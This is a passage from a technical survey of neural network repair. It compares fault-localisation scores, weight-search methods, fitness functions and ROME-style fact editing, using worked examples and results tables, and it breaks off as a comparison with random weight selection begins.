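pairwise score = Σ |a(negative input) − a(positive input)|

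Here a is the neuron's output. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, this means 100 million comparisons per neuron. Liang and colleagues therefore also give a faster score, which needs only two sums:

faster score = |Σ a(negative inputs) − Σ a(positive inputs)|

They present the second formula as a way to save time, but it does not measure the same thing. The following example has two failures and two successes:

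| Neuron | Output on failures | Output on successes | Pairwise score | Faster score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 20 | 0 |
| R | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 20 | 0 |

Neuron Q behaves very differently on failures, but one output is too low and the other too high, so the differences cancel and the faster score misses it. The pairwise score is high for Q, but it is equally high for R, which behaves identically on failures and successes. Any neuron whose output varies widely gets a high pairwise score, whatever the reason.

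The faster score also depends on the number of inputs. A neuron that always outputs 5 would score 4,000 on 100 failures and 900 successes, even though its output is the same for both. Comparing averages instead of sums would solve this problem but not the cancellation. Liang and colleagues use equal numbers of positive and negative inputs in their ACAS Xu experiments with this method, so unequal counts should not have affected those results.

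### Gradient loss and forward impact

The scores so far describe what neurons do, without measuring how much this affects the output. Arachne scores individual weights by their influence. In its first version, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, considered only the weights leading into the last layer and computed two quantities on the failing inputs:

- gradient loss = ∂L/∂w, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would change the loss
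- forward impact = o · w, where o is the output of the neuron that the weight comes from

A weight may do well on one measure and badly on the other. Arachne therefore doesn't add them up but keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of weights that no other weight beats on both measures. Consider four weights:

| Weight | Gradient loss | Forward impact | Beaten on both by | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
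| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | none | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | none | yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | B | no |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | none | yes |

A has the highest gradient loss and D the highest forward impact, so no candidate scores higher than either of them on both measures. B is also kept because A has a lower forward impact than B, and D has a lower gradient loss. C is excluded because B scores higher on both measures.

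The front includes D even though changing D slightly would hardly affect the loss. The size of the front also varies, and the developer cannot ask for a longer list. When Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne to a vision transformer, it selected only 11 weights on average. They also built a variant that ranks weights by the average of the two measures and selects as many as the developer wants. In the example, this variant would score A and B at 0.55, and C and D at 0.45. A list of two would leave out D even though it is on the Pareto front, and a list of four would also include C, which is not on the front.

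The first version ignores positive inputs during localisation, so it may select weights that the network needs for its correct answers. The later version, described in *Arachne*, samples as many positive inputs as there are negative ones and divides:

final score = score on negative inputs ÷ (1 + score on positive inputs)

It does this separately for gradient loss and forward impact. It also considers weights outside the last layer, which requires a new definition of forward impact. For a weight from neuron i to neuron j, the new definition is

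forward impact = (oᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) · ∂O/∂oⱼ

The fraction is the weight's share of the total signal reaching neuron j. The second factor measures how strongly the network's output O responds to that neuron.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also makes the comparison depend on the scale of the numbers. Suppose one weight has a gradient loss of 0.02 on both kinds of input, and another has 0.019 on negative inputs and zero on positive ones. The second is clearly the safer choice, but the first ranks higher, with a score of 0.0196 against 0.019. If all the gradients were a thousand times larger, the second would rank higher, with 19 against 0.95. Positive inputs therefore have little effect on the selection when gradients are small.

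### Using the training history

NeuRecover, the method of Tokui and colleagues, protects correct behaviour by comparing the final network with a copy saved k epochs earlier in training. Tokui and colleagues call inputs "regressed data" if the earlier copy classified them correctly but the final network does not, and "improved data" if the reverse is true. They reason that the network should be relatively easy to repair on regressed data, because it once classified those inputs correctly.

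NeuRecover ranks the weights in five ways and takes the top of each ranking. The set W contains the weights that changed most between the two copies. The sets B_reg and F_reg contain those with the largest gradient loss and forward impact on regressed data, and B_imp and F_imp are the equivalents for improved data. NeuRecover then selects

(B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

A selected weight must have changed a lot and rank highly on both measures for regressed data, but it must not rank highly on both for improved data. Suppose B_reg contains weights 1, 2, 3 and 5, F_reg contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and W contains 2, 3 and 6. Weights 2 and 3 are in all three sets. If weight 3 is also in both B_imp and F_imp, NeuRecover selects only weight 2.

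This rule is stricter than Arachne's and may leave no weights. Inputs that both copies get wrong provide no evidence, because they have neither regressed nor improved. In their experiments, Tokui and colleagues compared the final network with the copy from one pass earlier, so only very recent changes counted. NeuRecover examines all the fully connected layers but not the convolutional ones. It also needs a saved copy from training, so a developer who has only the finished network can't use it.

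### A score for transformers

RepTran, by Ishimoto and colleagues (July 2026), adapts Arachne's measures to transformers. Each transformer block contains an attention part, which combines information from different parts of the input, and a feed-forward network. In the vision transformer it repairs, the feed-forward network expands 768 numbers to 3,072 intermediate neurons and then reduces them back to 768. Every weight in this network connects to exactly one intermediate neuron, so RepTran can multiply the weight's scores by a score for that neuron.

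The neuron score has two parts. The first, VDiff, compares how a neuron varies on correct and misclassified inputs:

VDiff(i) = | Σⱼ |C_cor(i, j)| − Σⱼ |C_mis(i, j)| |

C_cor(i, j) and C_mis(i, j) are the covariances of neurons i and j on correctly classified and misclassified inputs, respectively. They measure how much the two neurons' outputs rise and fall together, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The second part, MisAct, is the neuron's average output on the misclassified inputs. RepTran rescales both parts to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so a neuron scores highly only if it behaves differently on misclassified inputs and is strongly active on them.

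For a weight connected to a neuron with score s, the final score is

p · (s × forward impact) + (1 − p) · (s × gradient loss)

after rescaling both products to lie between 0 and 1. The constant p is 0.5 in the main experiments. RepTran takes the weights with the highest scores, so unlike Arachne it lets the developer choose how many to change.

The neuron score takes one forward pass per input, although the gradient loss still requires backward passes. Its weakness is that it relies on few failing images. The 18 repair sets of Ishimoto and colleagues contain between 14 and 56, and a covariance estimated from so few has a large random error. VDiff sums the absolute values of 3,072 covariances, so these errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. When there are far more correct images than failures, a neuron may get a high VDiff partly because of this difference in sample size.

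RepTran selects weights only in the last of the transformer's 12 blocks. Ishimoto and colleagues justify this choice by noting that the average neuron score was consistently much higher there than in the earlier blocks. They also cite earlier work that found most "knowledge neurons" (feed-forward neurons associated with particular facts) in the final layer of a transformer.

### Fixing a neuron's value

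A neuron can be active during failures without causing them. Suppose two neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, but all of one neuron's outgoing weights are zero. DeepFault would give both the same score, even though that neuron has no effect on the output.

CARE, the method of Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, tests for an effect by intervening. It holds a neuron x at a value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

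causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

The "do" means that the method sets the neuron's value to β, rather than selecting inputs for which the value is already β. The choice of y depends on the fault. For a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network predict a class the attacker chose, y is the network's score for that class. For unfairness, y is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender.

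CARE ranks all the neurons and selects the top 10%. In one example, Sun and colleagues analysed a 139-neuron network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The analysis used about 12,400 samples, took 120 seconds and selected 13 neurons, a few of which stood out clearly from the rest.

Sun and colleagues prefer this to gradients because they think gradients capture only statistical correlation. That objection is too strong, since a gradient measures the effect of changing a neuron very slightly. But the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one. In the toy ReLU network, for example, raising one weight had no effect on an output until the weight passed 4/3.

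Interventions also have limits. The result depends on β, and some values of β may never occur in normal use. CARE tests one neuron at a time, so if either of two neurons is enough to cause a failure, neither may look important. Sun and colleagues note that CARE's running time grows linearly with the number of neurons. In practice it can grow faster, because each run of a larger network also takes longer. In their image classifiers, they applied CARE only to the fully connected layers, on the grounds that convolutional layers mostly extract local features such as edges and textures.

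### Causal tracing in language models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use a related kind of intervention to find where a language model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, takes a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and runs it three times:

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save the model's internal state at every word and layer.
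2. In the second run, they add random noise to the representation of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", which makes the model less likely to answer "Paris".
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one internal state to its saved value.

The indirect effect of that state is

P(correct answer, with the state restored) − P(correct answer, with noise only)

If the probability of "Paris" is 0.1 with noise and 0.6 after restoring one state, that state's indirect effect is 0.5. The third run must be repeated for each state, so a prompt of ten tokens (words or parts of words) in a model with 48 layers requires 480 runs. Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Their editing method, ROME, changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one of these networks.

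Causal tracing starts from a correct answer and looks for the states that carry the information, whereas the other methods compare failures with successes. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a state is faulty. Other researchers dispute whether the layers it identifies are the best ones to edit. Ishimoto and colleagues add that ROME relies on prompts that link a subject to an object through a relation, such as "is in the city of". An image classifier that confuses two classes has no such structure, and its repair must generalise to other images misclassified in the same way, rather than to rewordings of one prompt.

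### Sharing out the blame with Shapley values

SHARPEN (April 2026) addresses the problem of neurons that act together. It is by Sun and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CARE. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among players by giving each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

Suppose neurons A and B produce an output of 6 together, while A alone produces 2 and B alone produces 0. If A is added first, it contributes 2 and B then contributes 4. If B is added first, it contributes 0 and A then contributes 6. Each neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. The two values add up to the full output of 6.

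Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for large networks because the number of possible groups of neurons doubles with each added neuron. SHARPEN instead uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which compares each neuron's output with a reference value and propagates the contributions through the network in a single backward pass.

For a backdoor, SHARPEN does this for both the faulty network and the clean network from before the attack, using the same input with the trigger. The score of neuron j is

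|S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

where S is the neuron's approximate Shapley value. SHARPEN first averages this difference over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then selects the highest-scoring neurons within them. In one attacked image classifier, VGG16, the last two fully connected layers had the highest averages. Sun and colleagues selected neurons from these and from two of the later convolutional layers. An average over a layer can hide a fault, however, if the attack has changed only a few neurons in a large one.

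The need for a clean network is a more serious restriction. A company that discovers a backdoor in a model it downloaded may never have had a clean version, and if it had one, it could use that instead of repairing the model. Sun and colleagues describe the general procedure as comparing inputs that violate a property with inputs that do not, which would not need a second network, but they give formulas only for the backdoor case. They also name the amount of computation Shapley values require as a limitation for very large models.

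### How long localisation takes

Most timings come from papers that compare a new method with an older one. Liang and colleagues timed BIRDNN and CARE on the three ACAS Xu networks they also used to test retraining. Sun and colleagues timed SHARPEN and CARE on attacked image classifiers, and Ishimoto and colleagues timed RepTran and Arachne on their vision transformers.

| Network | Newer method | Older method |
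|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | BIRDNN: 0.07–0.08 s | CARE: 36–41 s |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | SHARPEN: 7.6 s | CARE: 43 s |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | SHARPEN: 4.3 s | CARE: 46 s |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | SHARPEN: 12.3 s | CARE: 34,324 s |
| Vision transformer, average of 18 tasks | RepTran: 17.6 s | Arachne: 21.0 s |

The hardware varies between rows, so only times in the same row are comparable. The developers of the newer method reported the times in every row, although CARE's developers report a similar 31 to 39 seconds for the ACAS Xu networks. Liang and colleagues do not state which of their two scores they timed, but it was presumably the faster one, since comparing 100 million pairs for each of about 300 neurons would normally take far longer than 0.07 seconds.

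The difference matters little for networks this small. On ACAS Xu, CARE's localisation took 11% to 18% of its total repair time, and the search for new weights took most of the rest. On VGG16, localisation took nine and a half hours and the search took about an hour and a half.

### How many to select, and whether they are at fault

The developer usually decides how long the list should be. A list that is too short may leave out weights that the repair needs, while one that is too long makes the search harder and may disturb more of the old behaviour. When Liang and colleagues repaired one layer of an ACAS Xu network at a time, five neurons were enough in every layer, but one or three were too few in some. SHARPEN worked best with 20 neurons per layer in one backdoor repair. For RepTran, selecting more than 236 weights brought little benefit.

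The neurons and weights that fault localisation selects are not necessarily where a fault began. Arachne looks for weights that it can usefully change, and these may include weights to which training gave sensible values. Repairs to a later layer can compensate for an error that arises in an earlier one, and repairs to the last layer often do.

Researchers have no independent record against which to check the lists of selected neurons and weights. In ordinary software, a programmer who fixes a bug can point to the faulty line, so researchers can measure how highly a tool ranked it. Sohn and colleagues observe that a network's faults emerge from training, so researchers cannot compile a benchmark of their causes. They also question whether a network that misbehaves contains a "fault" in the usual sense. Researchers therefore judge localisation mainly by the repairs that follow, for example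 by comparing them with repairs to randomly chosen weights.

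## How the selected weights are changed

After fault localisation has identified suspicious neurons or weights, a repair method still has to find new values for the weights. Most methods do this by search. They try many sets of values, run the network with each, and use the results to decide what to try next. A few instead calculate the new values directly or fix the outputs of the suspicious neurons.

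### Why the search needs a short list

Gradient descent uses a backward pass to compute a gradient for every weight, whereas a search without gradients gets only one score, for the whole network, from each set of values it tries. Testing the roughly 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network one at a time would take about 13,000 trials and would not show how they act together. Liang and colleagues allow BIRDNN about 2,000 trials. The ten neurons it selects have at most about 500 incoming weights, and the later version of *Arachne* usually selects fewer than 30 weights.

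With a method that doesn't use gradients, the developer can optimise anything that a program can compute, such as the number of inputs the network gets right. Gradient descent can't use that number directly because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every prediction the same, so the gradient is almost always zero.

### One round of particle swarm optimisation

BIRDNN and CARE both use particle swarm optimisation, which imitates the way flocks of birds and schools of fish move. Each particle is a complete set of values for the selected weights. BIRDNN uses 20 particles for up to 100 rounds. A particle has a position x (its current values) and a velocity v. It also keeps a record of p, the best position it has visited, and all particles share g, the best position that any of them has visited. Each round updates

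v ← ωv + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

The constant ω is 0.8, so a particle keeps most of its old velocity. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random, between 0 and 0.41, and set how strongly the particle moves towards its own best position and the swarm's best position.

For example, suppose a single weight has x = 1.0, v = 0.1, p = 1.2 and g = 1.6. If the random numbers are r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.3, the new velocity is 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.3, and the weight moves to 1.3. The method puts this value into the network, along with the particle's values for the other weights, and scores the result on the repair set. The new position becomes p if its score is the particle's best so far, and also becomes g if its score is the best of any particle so far.

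BIRDNN scores each particle on 10,000 negative and 10,000 positive inputs, so one round runs the network 400,000 times. This is quick for an ACAS Xu network but slow for a large image classifier. The search stops early after ten rounds without improvement.

Sun and colleagues, who developed CARE, and Liang and colleagues both describe starting every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. If the programs did exactly this, the swarm would never move, because x, p and g would all be equal and every term in the update would be zero. The programs must therefore spread the particles out somehow. The first version of Arachne, by Sohn and colleagues, draws each starting value at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in its layer.

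In CARE's income-prediction example, the search changed the weights of 13 neurons and ended in round 17. The largest difference between men's and women's chances of a favourable prediction fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. If a repair lowers accuracy by more than 3%, CARE rejects it and the developer has to search again with more emphasis on accuracy.

### BIRDNN against CARE

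Liang and colleagues ran both methods on three ACAS Xu networks and tested the repairs on 10,000 new negative inputs and 10,000 new positive ones:

| Network | BIRDNN: failures repaired | BIRDNN: total time | CARE: failures repaired | CARE: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ | 100% | 16.8 s | 100% | 201.3 s |
| N₁,₉ | 100% | 16.7 s | 99.99% | 370.4 s |
| N₂,₉ | 100% | 16.0 s | 99.35% | 197.6 s |

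Neither method had any measured drawdown. CARE's worst result left about 65 of the 10,000 failures.

Most of the difference comes from the search, which took about 16 to 17 seconds in BIRDNN and 161 to 329 in CARE. Liang and colleagues conclude that BIRDNN found more suitable neurons. But CARE usually selects 10% of neurons, which would be about 30 in these networks, so it may have been searching over more weights. The two programs may also differ in efficiency, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

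### Differential evolution and CMA-ES

The later version of Arachne replaced the swarm with differential evolution, which RepTran also uses. The method keeps a population of candidates, 100 in Arachne's case. To challenge a candidate, it picks three others at random and combines their values for each weight:

new value = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the three values are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9 and F is 0.6, the new value is 1.0 + 0.6 × (1.4 − 0.9) = 1.3. Arachne applies this to about 70% of the weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The new candidate replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well, so no candidate gets worse. The steps shrink as the population converges, because the differences between candidates get smaller.

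SHARPEN uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Sun and colleagues, who developed SHARPEN, chose this method because a swarm can perform poorly when the best value of one weight depends on another. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution centred on its current best estimate. After scoring them, it moves the centre towards the better ones and updates a covariance matrix that records how weights tend to change together in good candidates. If raising one weight helps only when another falls, later candidates will increasingly combine the two changes.

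The size of the matrix is another reason to keep the list short. It has about 125,000 distinct entries for 500 weights, but would have about 89 million for all the parameters of an ACAS Xu network.

The search method can change the balance between repair and accuracy. In five fairness repairs, Sun and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, which samples candidates from a shrinking region, and kept the same neurons. RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.4% on average and CMA-ES by 78.1%, but accuracy fell by 3.0% with RACOS and 1.8% with CMA-ES.

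### What the search rewards

The fitness function turns a candidate's performance into the score that guides the search. The main ones are:

| Method | Fitness function | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne, first version | (patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + (intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1) | maximise |
| Arachne, later version | Σ score(positive inputs) + α · Σ score(negative inputs) | maximise |
| CARE | (1 − α) · violations + α · (1 − accuracy) | minimise |
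| BIRDNN | α · violations + β · drawdown | minimise |
| SHARPEN | w₁ · violation + w₂ · accuracy loss + w₃ · activation gap + w₄ · size of change | minimise |

In Arachne's first function, "patched" is the number of negative inputs that the candidate corrects, and "intact" is the number of positive inputs that stay correct. L_neg and L_pos are the losses on the negative and positive inputs. In the later version, an input scores 1 if the network gets it right and 1/(loss + 1) if not.

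BIRDNN measures violations as the share of negative inputs that still violate the specification. With the weights Liang and colleagues used, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, removing two more percentage points of violations offsets up to three points of drawdown.

SHARPEN's first two terms serve much the same purpose. The third rewards candidates whose internal activations on the violating inputs are similar to the original network's activations on harmless ones. The fourth is the sum of squared weight changes. For backdoors, the first term combines attack success with accuracy on clean data, so accuracy counts twice.

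A larger α favours repair in BIRDNN and the later Arachne but accuracy in CARE, so the symbol is easy to misread across papers.

A small example shows how much the formula matters. Suppose Arachne has 5 negative and 200 positive inputs, the numbers used in several of Sohn and colleagues' experiments. Candidate A corrects four failures but breaks six positive inputs, while candidate B corrects two and breaks none. Every wrong answer has a loss of 1, every right answer has a loss of 0.1, and L_neg and L_pos are averages. For A, the first function gives

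(4 + 1)/(0.28 + 1) + (194 + 1)/(0.127 + 1) = 3.9 + 173.0 = 176.9

For B, it gives

(2 + 1)/(0.64 + 1) + (200 + 1)/(0.1 + 1) = 1.8 + 182.7 = 184.6

after rounding. In the later version, each wrong answer scores 0.5:

| Fitness function | Candidate A | Candidate B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 176.9 | 184.6 | B |
| Later version, α = 1 | 201.5 | 203.5 | B |
| Later version, α = 10 | 242 | 235 | A |

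The later version prefers A whenever α is above 3, and its default is 10.

Under the first function, the search can also gain more by making right answers more confident than by correcting wrong ones. If a candidate halves the loss on the positive inputs from 0.1 to 0.05 without changing any prediction, B's score rises by 8.7. Correcting all five failures perfectly would bring the first term to only 6. The later version prevents this by giving every right answer the same score.

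### What protects the old behaviour

Changing only a few weights does not by itself protect positive inputs. The later Arachne paper varied α while repairing a CIFAR-10 classifier that often mistook cats for dogs. With α = 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α = 1, the repair fixed only 5.7% of the cat images and broke 3.8% of the dog images. Since α does not affect which weights are chosen, the difference came from how much the positive inputs counted in the search.

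Tokui and colleagues ran a similar test on nine image classifiers. They kept NeuRecover's method of selecting weights and compared Arachne's first fitness function with their own. Theirs replaces the numbers of patched and intact inputs with shares:

(share patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + α · (share intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1)

With raw counts, the balance between repair and protection depends on how many inputs of each kind the developer includes. The 200 positive inputs dominated the score in the example above, but failures would dominate if the repair set contained far more of them than positive inputs.

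| Network and data | Function | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 37.5% | 18.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | NeuRecover | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| VGG19, Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 30.6% | 20.1% |
| VGG19, Fashion-MNIST | NeuRecover | 7.5% | 1.5% |

The break rate was lower with NeuRecover's function than with Arachne's in eight of the nine networks. In seven of those eight, the repair rate was lower too, which means much of the reduction in breaks came from attempting less repair. In both examples in the table, overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points or less with NeuRecover's function and by 8 to 12 points with Arachne's.

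Arachne samples positive inputs at random, whereas NeuRecover picks those with the largest errors. These are close to the boundary between classes, so Tokui and colleagues expect that if a candidate keeps them correct, it will probably keep easier ones correct too.

### Luck and settings

Because the search is random, two runs on the same network can give different repairs. Sohn and colleagues tested the first version of Arachne on three deliberately undertrained classifiers, making 30 attempts on each to correct one randomly chosen failure without breaking any of 200 positive inputs. The success rates were 20% on Fashion-MNIST, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. Each attempt targeted a different failure, so these rates reflect both the randomness of the search and the difficulty of the inputs. Running the search again helps when an attempt failed by chance, but may not help when the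 input is hard to correct.

Results also depend on settings the developer has to choose. When Sun and colleagues repaired a bank-marketing classifier with CARE, the remaining unfairness was 0.1 percentage points with the setting α at 0.1 and 3.7 points with α at 0.9. On the income network, reducing α to 0.2 improved fairness but lowered accuracy from 88% to 83%. They chose different values of α for different networks.

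The car-image study by Nakagawa and colleagues shows most clearly how much adjustment a strict requirement can need. Fujitsu had 10,186 images of cars in seven classes and wanted to correct errors in particular groups of images without breaking any that the classifier already got right. Fujitsu had not saved the training history that NeuRecover needs, so the team used a simplified version that compares weights on failures and successes instead. They tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times, for a total of 660 searches.

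| Images to repair | Overall accuracy kept | No new errors in the targeted group |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | yes | no |
| Front and back views | yes | yes |
| Front and back views, rare in training but common later | yes | yes |

The two successful cases improved overall accuracy only slightly. When Nakagawa and colleagues required that repairs cause no new errors on either the training or the test data, they typically repaired zero or one image. Some settings avoided new errors by leaving the weights almost unchanged. Because so many combinations were tried, the best one may also have avoided new errors partly by chance.

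Giving intact inputs more weight reduced both new errors and repairs. On the third task, the team compared lists of 16, 32, 53 and 76 weights, and the list of 32 caused the fewest new errors, so a shorter list was not always safer. On this task, they also set a candidate's fitness to zero if it broke any of the 500 sampled positive inputs.

Doubling the sample of positive inputs from 500 to 1,000 increased the number of new errors. Nakagawa and colleagues attribute this to the fitness function, in which the larger sample halves the penalty for each error. But a representative sample of 1,000 would also contain about twice as many newly misclassified images, so the total penalty should stay about the same. The increase may therefore have another cause, such as random variation between searches.

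They also note that the fitness function counts every corrected image equally, so the search favours images that are easy to correct. A rare but dangerous failure would need to count for more.

### Solving and freezing instead of searching

NNrepair, the method of Usman and colleagues, avoids random search by using a constraint solver on the blamed weights. Suppose a neuron should be off for a failing input but currently receives 0.6. One suspicious weight, −1.5, multiplies an earlier output of 2 and so contributes −3, while everything else contributes 3.6. The neuron turns off if

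3.6 + 2w ≤ 0

so w must be −1.8 or lower. Further inputs add further constraints, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them all. When the repair is in an intermediate layer, putting the neuron in its usual state doesn't guarantee the right final answer, because the later layers still have to process the result.

The CARE paper compares the method with NNrepair on backdoors in two image classifiers. CARE reduced the attack success rate by 99.9% on average and NNrepair by 19.3%, while accuracy fell by 1.5% with CARE and 5.9% with NNrepair. The paper suggests that NNrepair did worse because it repairs only one layer at a time, and a fault may extend across several.

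IDNN, a method from 2024, freezes the outputs of the blamed neurons at fixed values, much as CARE does temporarily during localisation, and doesn't change the weights. Freezing a ReLU neuron at a value of zero or more is equivalent to setting all its incoming weights to zero and its constant to the frozen value. The neuron then no longer responds to the input, so anything useful it did for positive inputs is also lost.

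In the fairness tests run by SHARPEN's developers, IDNN reduced unfairness by 68.4% on average and lowered accuracy by 4.0%. SHARPEN did better on both averages, although IDNN reduced unfairness more for gender in the income data.

### ROME's one-step edit

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes a single fact in a language model by calculating a new weight matrix with a formula. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second weight matrix of a feed-forward network as a memory. The matrix W receives a list of numbers k, called a key, which represents the subject. It returns another list, v, called a value, which carries information about that subject. The edit has to store a new pair, k* and v*, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible:

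minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

K and V contain the old keys and values, and Ŵ is the new matrix. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- k* is the key for the subject, such as "Space Needle". ROME averages it over texts in which the subject follows various short random openings.
- v* is the value that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris". ROME finds it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
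- v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now.
- C = KKᵀ records which directions are common among ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it once, from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the update is a column multiplied by a row. This is a matrix of rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

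For any other key k, the edit changes the memory's output by

(v* − Wk*) · [(C⁻¹k*) · k] / [(C⁻¹k*) · k*]

When k equals k*, the fraction is 1 and the edited weights produce exactly the new value. For other keys, the fraction measures interference, much like the inner product of gradients in fine-tuning. Suppose the old keys are four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), and the new key is (1, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and the fraction is 0.2 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare one. Without C, it would be 0.5 for both, so ROME's use of C reduces interference with common keys but increases it with rare ones.

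Meng and colleagues tested single edits on 7,500 false statements, using GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An edit succeeds if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. The last column covers similar subjects whose answers should stay the same:

| Method | New fact | Same fact reworded | Similar subjects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
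| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Human readers found its text more consistent with the new fact than the text from the limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

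### Successive edits and realistic use

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its formula doesn't specifically protect earlier edits, because C comes from ordinary text. In the small example, suppose a second edit uses the key (0, 1). The fraction for the first edit's key, (1, 1), is then 1, so the second edit adds its full correction to the first edited value.

Real keys have thousands of entries and usually overlap much less, but small shifts can accumulate. If each later edit moved an earlier value by 1% of a typical correction, 1,000 edits would move it by about 32% of a typical correction if the shifts were in random directions, and by ten times a typical correction if they all pointed the same way. A method that inserts many facts together can account for them all at once. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes MEMIT, a successor to ROME, as effective for up to 10,000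 facts.

How well an edit appears to work depends heavily on the test. Meng and colleagues used a standard question set to measure accuracy on unrelated facts after editing with seven methods. Every result was between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% without an edit. Plain fine-tuning looked almost harmless on this test because unrelated facts are the least likely to suffer, but the table above shows that it badly damaged answers about similar subjects.

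Many evaluations also use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains as giving the model the question and the correct answer, then having it predict all the answer's tokens in a single pass. A mistake in the first token then can't affect the second. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures with everything else held constant. Every editing method scored lower when the model generated its own answer, and the weaker methods lost the most.

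Even a model that produces the new answer may not be using it as a fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested this by having edited models judge whether statements were true or false. For example, after an edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model had to judge the statement that her mother tongue was English. The paper concludes from the results on Qwen2.5 that editing pushes the new answer too aggressively, regardless of what the question means.

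## Tests of whether localisation helps

A proper test of whether fault localisation helps keeps the optimiser and the number of weights fixed and changes only the rule for choosing the weights, most obviously to random selection. A successful repair isn't enough evidence, because the optimiser might have done just as well with other weights. Comparing whole methods, such as BIRDNN and CARE, isn't enough either, because they may differ in more than the neurons they select.

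### Suspicious weights against random ones

Sohn and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the first version of Arachne. They repeated the single-failure repairs described earlier, in which Arachne with full localisation corrected the image in 63% of runs on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. When Arachne chose weights by gradient loss alone, the rates fell to 33% and 23%, and when it chose them at random, it never corrected the image.

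However, both alternatives received only one weight, whereas full localisation took the 20 weights with the highest gradient loss and kept all those on the Pareto front. The last layer of the traffic-sign classifier has 176,128 weights, so changing one at random was very unlikely to help, however good Arachne's ranking was.

In 30 repairs of the most common traffic-sign error in the same study, Arachne selected an average of 4.5 weights per repair and 72 different weights in total. Without any overlap between repairs, the total would have been about 134. When the failures were of random kinds, Arachne selected 150 different weights, compared with 161 if none had overlapped. Arachne therefore tends to select the same weights for similar failures.

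Sun and colleagues matched the numbers when they tested SHARPEN. They used it to repair the highest-scoring neurons, the same number of random neurons, or the same number of lowest-scoring ones. The table shows how much each repair reduced the success of attacks or the unfairness of predictions:

| Fault | Highest-scoring | Random | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
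| Adversarial attacks, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race, census income network | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

Localisation was essential in the image classifier but less so in the census network, where even the least suspicious neurons allowed some repair. This is probably because the census network is smaller, so a given number of neurons makes up a larger share of it and a random selection is more likely to include some that matter. The choice of neurons still mattered much more than the choice of optimiser. Replacing CMA-ES with RACOS changed the reduction in racial unfairness by less than three percentage points, while replacing the selected neurons with random ones changed it by 54.

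Ishimoto and colleagues provide the largest of these tests, with 18 repair tasks on vision transformers and five runs of each. They matched RepTran and Arachne with random selections of the same size:

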